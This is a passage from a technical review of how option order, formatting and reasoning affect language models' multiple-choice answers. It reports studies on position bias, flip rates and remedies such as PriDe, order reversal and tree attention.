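Reasoning reduced the loss by 0.41 points, which is statistically significant but small. The last column, calculated from the accuracies, suggests that even this gain came from the model making fewer errors overall. The changes increased the number of errors by about a third with or without reasoning.

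One likely reason is that the model has to reason from the damaged text. GPT-5, acting as a judge, rated the reasoning about 2 points lower out of 100 when the question was altered, and reasoning with higher ratings led to the right answer more often. But none of the three changes affected only the format, so the result may not apply to separators or option order.

It is also unclear how much the models reasoned in the main experiment. The paper says they had to output the answer letter, but its published instruction tells them to analyse the question first and allows any reasoning before the letter.

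For answer position, reasoning seems to help more. In the table from Li and colleagues, asking models to think step by step, without giving them examples, narrowed the gap for six of the eight. The gap stayed at 3.6 points for GPT-5.2 and widened from 1.6 to 3.4 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Adding five worked examples brought most gaps below 2 points but raised GPT-5.2's to 8.1. The paper also describes models with a built-in thinking mode as nearly immune, but on multiple-choice questions it tested only two DeepSeek models in that mode, and one of them already had little bias without it.

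Position bias can also grow when models reason. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) gave four models with 8 or 9 billion parameters economic choices that have no correct answer. When the models explained their reasoning first, the estimated position bias grew in all four. In Gemma 2 9B, for example, it rose from 0.72 to 2.13. In Qwen 3 8B, it also changed direction.

The difference between the two kinds of task may explain this. On an exam question, a model can work out the answer and then look for it in the list, whatever its position. A question of preference may have no answer to work out, so the reasoning can start from the option the model was already more likely to choose and add arguments for it.

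However, a model can give correct answers and still be sensitive to answer order. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked models to choose between an original research design and a version with a planted flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the most visible order effects, although 92.0% of its correct choices came with the right explanation. Several models reasoned for longer and were less confident when the original design came second. Order can therefore affect a model's reasoning as well as its final choice.

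As reported earlier, reasoning hardly changed the flip rate of a Llama model Hanna and Feng tested, and GPT-5.2, a reasoning model, was still sensitive to the order of worked examples.

The evidence from open-ended mathematics is less clear. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems where models write out their working, padding lowered Qwen-32B's score from 65.1% to 20.5%, while Llama-3.3-70B lost only 4.5 points. *Brittlebench* interprets Qwen's loss as unstable reasoning. But 65% is a low score for such a model on these problems, which suggests that the scoring software was already missing some of its answers before the padding was added.

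### How much room a score has to move

For two orders, the limit on flips that Ok and colleagues derived is the total number of errors in both runs. On the law exam, GPT-5 made 12 errors in the original order and 13 after the shuffle, so at most 25 of its 1,037 results (2.4%) could have changed. The 7-billion-parameter model made 449 and 441 errors, so up to 890 results (86%) could have changed. The table compares this limit with the number of results that changed, using error counts calculated from the published accuracies.

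| Model | Errors in both runs | Results that changed | Changed, as a share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 25 | 5 | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 | 7 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 43 | 11 | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51 | 25 | 49% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 60 | 32 | 53% |
| QwQ-32B | 140 | 64 | 46% |
| R1 Distill 7B | 890 | 308 | 35% |
| R1 Distill Llama 8B | 765 | 259 | 34% |

The 7-billion-parameter model's results changed about sixty times as often as GPT-5's, but the difference is less than twofold relative to the limit. The small models even appear more stable than DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2.

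That last impression is misleading. If a model had the same chance of being right on every question, its expected share in the last column would equal its accuracy. That is 57% for the 7-billion model and 97% for Kimi K2, so 35% is high for the small model. Adjusted for this, GPT-5 is about three times as steady as the 7-billion model, not sixty times. The counts for the three commercial models are also so small that a few different results would change their percentages a lot.

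Despite this limit, GPT-5's steady score is evidence against a strong preference for one answer position, which would have lowered its accuracy on the shuffled questions below 98.7%. But the exam contains very few questions that are difficult for GPT-5, and those are the ones on which the margin account predicts flips. The result could be quite different on a test where GPT-5 scored 60%.

### Why the verdicts conflict

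The two studies that disagree most about GPT-5 measured different things, so their results can both be true. The law exam study reordered the answer options but left the text intact, and GPT-5 reasoned at length. In *Brittlebench* it reasoned very little, and typos, the most harmful change, lowered its score by 9.3 points. As on the law exam, GPT-5 was steady under padding, the *Brittlebench* change closest to a pure change of format.

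Whether a study measures averages or individual answers explains more of the disagreement. In *VMMU*, Dang, Vo and colleagues (2025) shuffled the options of Vietnamese exam questions that include images. Accuracy changed by an average of only 0.33 points and the ranking of the models stayed the same, so they concluded that position bias did not drive their findings. This check is enough for comparing models. But the accuracy of the two distilled models on the law exam also changed by less than a point, even though at least a quarter of their results switched between right and wrong. Dang and colleagues don't report how many individual answers changed, so the same could be true of their models.

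## Attempts to remove the effect

Removing a model's preference for the letter A makes its accuracy more even across letters but barely changes how often reordering the options flips its answer. This suggests that the preference does not cause most flips. Other remedies prevent all flips, some with a large loss of accuracy and some with almost none.

### Dividing out a letter preference

Contextual calibration estimates a model's preferences from an empty question. PriDe, the correction that Zheng and colleagues developed, estimates them from real questions by reordering the options. It treats the probability of each letter as a product:

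$$P_{\mathrm{observed}}(i) = \frac{1}{Z}\, P_{\mathrm{prior}}(i)\, P_{\mathrm{content}}(o_i)$$

where $P_{\mathrm{prior}}(i)$ is the model's preference for letter $i$, $o_i$ is the option shown at that letter, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The method assumes that the prior stays with the letter and the content term stays with the option when the options move.

PriDe first takes a small sample of the test questions, such as 5%, and asks each one under every rotation of its options. Each option then appears once at each letter, so the content terms affect all letters equally. Averaging the log probabilities over the $K$ rotations leaves only the prior:

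$$P_{\mathrm{prior}}(i) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log P^{(k)}_{\mathrm{observed}}(i)\right)$$

The method then averages the priors over the sample and divides the letter probabilities for all other questions by that average. It doesn't need the correct answer to any question.

In a two-option version of the liquid metal question, the content terms might be 0.6 for mercury and 0.4 for iron, and the model's prior might be 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B.

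| | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron at A, mercury at B | 0.61 | 0.39 | iron |
| Mercury at A, iron at B | 0.78 | 0.22 | mercury |
| Estimated prior | 0.70 | 0.30 | |
| First row divided by the prior, rescaled | 0.40 | 0.60 | mercury |

The model originally picks A in both orders. After the correction, it picks mercury in both.

The correction works perfectly here because it uses this question's own prior. Using an average prior instead can create an order effect on a question where the model has no letter preference. If the model gives the right option 0.6 in either position, and the average prior is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, then placing the right option at A gives corrected scores of 0.6/0.7 = 0.86 for A and 0.4/0.3 = 1.33 for B. The model therefore switches to the wrong option, though it still answers correctly when the right option is at B.

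Zheng and colleagues found that the prior barely changed whether they estimated it from 2% or 20% of the questions. A prior estimated from one group of subjects also worked on others, though accuracy sometimes fell slightly when the subjects were very different. When they told GPT-3.5 that the options had been shuffled and that it should consider them without bias, the unevenness of its accuracy between letters rose from 5.5 to 6.1 points.

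### Even letters, unstable answers

Ok and colleagues compared PriDe with another remedy on 41 open models and 12 benchmarks. The other remedy presents each question with its options in one order and in the reverse order, multiplies each option's two probabilities, and picks the option with the largest product.

To see what each remedy changes, they split a common bias score into two factors. The score is the standard deviation of the shares of answers that fall on each letter, over all rotations. A question with a stable answer puts exactly one answer on each letter, so only flipping questions can make the shares uneven. Therefore

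$$\mathrm{SD}(\text{all answers}) = \text{flip rate} \times \mathrm{SD}(\text{answers to flipping questions})$$

For example, one model might flip on 40% of four-option questions and pick A 30% of the time on those questions, while another flips on only 10% but picks A 45% of the time on those. If both pick A 25% of the time on the remaining questions, both pick A 27% of the time overall, so a score based on totals can't distinguish frequent flips with a mild preference for A from rare flips with a strong one.

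PriDe mainly reduced the preference, and the reversal method mainly reduced the flips. The results below are for tests with at least three options. The gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the model's accuracy when the correct answer is at its best letter and when it is at its worst. A stable wrong answer is a wrong answer that the model gives under every rotation of the options.

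| Remedy | Gap | Pairs of models that change rank | Change in accuracy | Change in stable wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | 15.4% | | |
| PriDe | 9.6 | 15.4% | +0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Reversal | 8.2 | 10.6% | +2.8 points | +6.2 points |
| PriDe, then reversal | 5.3 | 10.6% | +2.9 points | +6.6 points |

Both remedies roughly halved the gap. Reversal also removed about a third of the flips, but PriDe left the flip rate almost unchanged because nearly as many questions started flipping as stopped, as in the example above.

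The letter preference seems to be real, because the answers became more uneven when the researchers assigned the estimated prior to the wrong letters and divided by it. But removing the average preference hardly affects the flip rate, so that preference can't be the main reason answers flip.

Reversing the order of the options doesn't cancel every position preference either. With four options, it swaps A with D and B with C. A preference that declines steadily from A to D cancels out, but a preference for both ends of the list over the middle remains.

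A lower flip rate is not always an improvement, as the last column of the table shows. Stable wrong answers increased more than twice as much as accuracy. Nine out of ten of these new stable wrong answers were the option the model had already chosen most often across the different orders. Combining orders therefore mostly reveals the option the model favours overall, which can be wrong.

### Hiding the list

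If the list of options causes the effect, a tester can have the model answer before it sees the options. Hanna and Feng tried this on four models. The model first writes an answer to the question without the options, then receives that answer with the options and picks the one that matches. In another version, a program picks the match by comparing the texts. They also showed the model one option at a time, asked for a score from 0 to 100, and took the option with the highest score.

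The table gives accuracy, then flip rate, in percent, on 1,140 MMLU questions. The zeros in the last two rows follow from the design, because the model is never given a list.

| Procedure | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 59.1 / 54.7 | 74.3 / 31.2 | 84.5 / 22.5 | 81.8 / 20.3 |
| Two-stage, model matches | 59.4 / 49.4 | 68.5 / 31.8 | 83.1 / 16.5 | 81.6 / 12.6 |
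| Two-stage, program matches | 37.4 / 0 | 40.7 / 0 | 44.7 / 0 | 46.7 / 0 |
| One option at a time | 55.9 / 0 | 67.5 / 0 | 85.9 / 0 | 82.5 / 0 |

In the test shown in the second row, Hanna and Feng repeated only the matching step for each new order, so the written answer stayed the same. Llama still changed its choice on about half of the questions. Order can therefore affect the choice even after the model has written an answer. Some of these changes probably occurred because the written answer matched none of the options, so the model had to guess. Others may be noise from the commercial servers.

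Accuracy and flip rate often did not change together. The two-stage procedure lowered GPT's flip rate by nearly 8 points without significantly changing its accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, the same procedure raised Llama's flip rate from 30.0% to 36.3% and lowered its accuracy from 77.2% to 70.0%. Reasoning before a direct answer improved both measures for GPT on MMLU by about 7 points each. It raised Llama's accuracy by 6.5 points but hardly changed its flip rate.

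When scoring options one at a time, Llama and Qwen often gave two options the same top score, and on about a fifth of the MMLU questions the tie-break alone decided whether the answer was correct. The method also can't sensibly score "all of the above", which refers to options the model doesn't see.

Taking a majority vote over four rotations of the answer order raised accuracy by 0.3 to 2.8 points but required four times as many requests. When the models also reasoned before answering, the vote gave the highest accuracy in seven of the eight combinations of model and test.

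### An audit of decision models

Decision models, such as the small model Laya described earlier, are built specifically to choose from a list. They read a question and its options once and return a probability for each option, without writing any text. Companies use them for quick choices inside larger systems, such as where to send a customer's message or which tool an AI agent should use next. Often no person checks the result, and another program determines the order of the options.

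Liu and colleagues tested ten models in November 2026, eight of them open and two of them commercial services. They asked each question in as many orders as it had options, so that each option appeared once in each position. On MMLU-Pro, worst-case accuracy was lower than average accuracy by 13.5% to 64.2% of the average.

Long lists caused larger losses. CLINC150 asks which of up to 151 requests a customer is making. The table gives average accuracy minus worst-case accuracy, in points:

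| Number of options | OpenAI Decisions API | Jev (TypeSafe AI) | Kev 4B | Mammoth 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 12.2 | 0.0 |
| 50 | 19.1 | 7.4 | 26.0 | 0.0 |
| 151 | 47.8 | 17.0 | 37.8 | 2.6 |

OpenAI's service lost 2.2% of its average accuracy with 4 options and 55.8% with 151. Part of this increase comes from the measure, because the number of orders grows with the number of options. A model with an independent 0.5% chance of error in each order would get 98% of questions right in all 4 orders, but only 47% in all 151. The pairwise flip rate, which doesn't have this problem, was 13.5% for OpenAI's service with 151 options, so two orders usually gave the same answer.

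Small instabilities also add up over tasks with several steps. In a test of website use, Mammoth's worst-case success rate was 88.8% of its average at the first step, but only 53.8% by the fifth.

Liu and colleagues conclude that larger models tend to be more robust but that size doesn't remove the problem. They note that Mammoth, with 27 billion parameters, lost only about 3 points less than the 2.2-billion-parameter d3-nano on MMLU-Pro and on the website test. On MMLU-Pro, however, the difference is much bigger as a share of average accuracy. d3-nano lost a third of its accuracy (13.3 points from an average of about 40%), while Mammoth lost 13.5% (10.4 points from an average of 77%). The two models come from different developers, so size may not be the only reason for the difference.

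### Eight remedies on one model

To compare remedies fairly, Liu and colleagues trained their own 1.7-billion-parameter decision model and applied eight remedies to the same design. The table shows results averaged over seven tests, except for the remedy that averages over rotations, which needed too much compute to run on the longest lists.

| Remedy | Average accuracy | Average minus worst case | Model runs per question |
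|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.9% | 10.4 points | 1 |
| PriDe | 67.9% | 12.5 | 1, plus rotations for 5% of questions |
| Separate temperature for each place | 68.0% | 10.4 | 1 |
| Training with a new order in each of two epochs | 68.6% | 9.8 | 1 |
| Average over 8 random orders | 68.7% | 3.5 | 8 |
| Shortlist, then average over its rotations | 68.5% | 0 | about 5 on MMLU, 98 with 151 options |
| Encoding options separately from the question | 60.5% | 0 | 1, in separate pieces |
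| Tree attention, no retraining | 66.8% | 0 | 1 |
| Tree attention, trained | 67.9% | 0 | 1 |

The temperature method rescales the probabilities at each place by a different amount. Like PriDe, it applies the same correction to every question, and neither method helped. Liu and colleagues infer that most of the model's order sensitivity depends on the particular question. The model may also have had little general preference to correct, because correct answers were spread evenly over all places in its training data. Most of the harm from PriDe occurred on the three smallest tests, which had 60 to 151 options. On a test of 200 questions, a 5% sample provides only 10 questions for estimating a preference for every place.

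Training on shuffled options helped more than it appears from the table. After four passes through the training data with the options in the same order, the gap between average and worst-case accuracy was 14.2 points, compared with 9.5 when the order changed on each pass. But repeating the data lowered accuracy on unfamiliar tests, from 59.5% for the original model to 57.1%.

Averaging over random answer orders reduced the gap steadily but slowly, to 7.0 points with two orders, 5.0 with four and 3.5 with eight. On MMLU-Pro, averaging over ten rotations left a larger gap (8.7 points) than averaging over eight random orders (7.8 points). Liu and colleagues suggest that rotations preserve some bias because the options keep the same neighbours.

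### Tree attention

An ordinary model processes each option after the ones listed before it. Tree attention removes this dependence by treating the options as separate branches that all start from the question. It changes two things. Tokens in one option can't use information from any other option, so in the attention sum given earlier,

$$w_{ij} = 0 \quad \text{if tokens } i \text{ and } j \text{ belong to different options}$$

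Every option also starts at the same position number, as if it came directly after the question. In the liquid metal example, the model processes "Mercury" with only the question before it, so the model's internal state for that option is the same wherever it appears in the list. The model then compares the options at a final token, which can attend to the question and all the options. Attention computes a weighted sum, which doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so the result is the same for every order.

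Tree attention lowered average accuracy from 67.9% to 66.8% when it was applied to the finished model without retraining. A model trained with tree attention from the start matched the original's 67.9%. Each training step took about 20% longer, but at inference the model processed about as many questions per second as the original.

Encoding the options separately from the question also gives exact invariance, but it lowered the score by 7.4 points. In that design, the model processes each option without seeing the question. It did especially badly on questions with a negation, such as "which is not", scoring 44.4% compared with the original model's 68.0%. It seems that the model can process each option without seeing the others, as long as it sees the question.

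Tree attention does little harm to performance, which shows that the original model didn't need the order of the list to answer these tests. It used the order because the standard design makes it available. The result also suggests that the order effect wasn't masking much additional ability, since worst-case accuracy rose from 57.5% to 67.9% but average accuracy stayed the same. On questions where the original model's answer changed between right and wrong depending on the order, the stable model gives a single answer, and it was right no more often than the original was on average.

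Exact invariance doesn't by itself make a model the best choice. Liu and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter version with tree attention, which averaged 74.3% accuracy. The slightly larger d3-mini, an ordinary model with different training data, averaged 78.9%, and even its worst-case accuracy was 72.7%.

### Position numbers and visibility

Decision models don't write text, so the same approach could work less well in models that do. *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Cheng, Zhang and Qiu, 2026) applied it to three models that take images as well as text and have 3 to 7 billion parameters.

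One approach is to remove the option letters. On 191 questions about images, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave the same answer in every order for 17.3% of questions when its answers were chosen by comparing the probabilities of the letters. Comparing the option texts instead raised this to 46.1%, and also deleting the letters raised it to 61.3%. The letters therefore account for much of this model's instability, but its answers to nearly 40% of the questions still changed without them.

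Next they tested the two ways in which order can enter a transformer. They gave each option a fixed position number, or a fixed set of tokens that it could use, wherever it stood in the list. These are LLaVA's results on 75 four-option questions, each in all 24 orders:

| What they fixed | Same answer in all 24 orders | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.3% | 38.9% |
| Position numbers | 20.0% | 28.7% |
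| Visible tokens | 26.7% | 30.2% |
| Both | 96.0% | 32.4% |

Fixing only the position numbers, or only which tokens each token could attend to, made the answers less stable, probably because the two then contradicted each other. Fixing both removed nearly all the flips, which is direct evidence that together they produce the order effect.

They then blocked attention between options and gave them a shared starting position, as in tree attention. With these changes, 93.3% of questions were stable and average accuracy was 39.6%. The remaining flips came from rounding, which varies slightly with the order in which a computer adds numbers. Every answer was stable when they used more precise arithmetic or always added the numbers in the same order. More precise arithmetic alone did not help the unmodified model.

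The effect on accuracy varied more in Cheng and colleagues' wider tests, which also reordered images and worked examples and swapped the order of the image and question. Blocking attention made answers more stable in all 24 combinations of model and test, but average accuracy fell in 18 of them. The drop was especially clear when blocking kept the question from interacting with the image. On one test, letting the two interact raised Qwen's accuracy from 56.5% to 79.9%. They also trained the attention layers to reproduce the original model's probabilities, which improved accuracy with the modified attention.

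Tree attention therefore does little harm when the items can be understood separately, as most answer options can. It suits "all of the above" less well, because that option refers to the others and the model can't combine them until the final comparison.

### Training on many formats

Separators have no equivalent of tree attention. Reordering the options leaves the same tokens in the prompt, so a model can ignore their order. But replacing a colon with a dash gives the model a different token, and it has to learn that the two mean the same thing.

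Su and colleagues tried to teach models to ignore formatting by using random separators, without success. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis, compared several training methods on a wider range of prompt changes. Two small models and two 8-billion-parameter models were trained on 48 datasets, using human-written prompt templates, and tested on 11 new datasets. The templates differ in wording as well as structure, so the results don't isolate the effect of formatting.

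Mixing all the templates in random order gave the highest accuracy in three of the four models but didn't reliably make answers more consistent. The thesis suggests this is because the gradients from different templates, which indicate how to adjust each parameter in training, partly cancel out. When the same examples appeared under different templates, the gradients from at least two templates had opposite directions for 57% of one model's parameters. Averaging the gradients reduced their size by about a fifth.

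The thesis therefore merges the gradients differently. For each parameter, it ignores the gradients closest to zero, finds the sign with the larger total magnitude, and averages only the gradients with that sign. If three templates give +0.5, +0.3 and −0.4, the ordinary average is 0.13, while the merged value is 0.4, the average of the two positive gradients.

In the two small models, this method roughly halved how much the score for a single question varied between templates. It lowered accuracy in one of them and gave the best accuracy of any method in the other. The advantage disappeared in the two larger models, where training adjusted only a small set of added parameters. Even so, the lowest variance in the small models, 0.06, was at least twice that of the best larger models. Across the four models, the gap between the best and worst template was still 34% to 57% of average performance.

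The consistency measure may also overstate the method's benefit. It includes only questions that a model answers correctly under at least one template, so a question that the model starts getting wrong under every template drops out, which lowers the average variance. Merging made the answers consistent in four of the six unstable examples examined closely in the thesis, including one where the answer was wrong every time.

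Some of the remaining sensitivity depends on how the thesis scored the answers. Its main score compares the model's written reply with a reference answer. Comparing the likelihoods of the possible answers instead shrank the gap between templates in every model, so part of these models' problem was writing the answer in the expected form.
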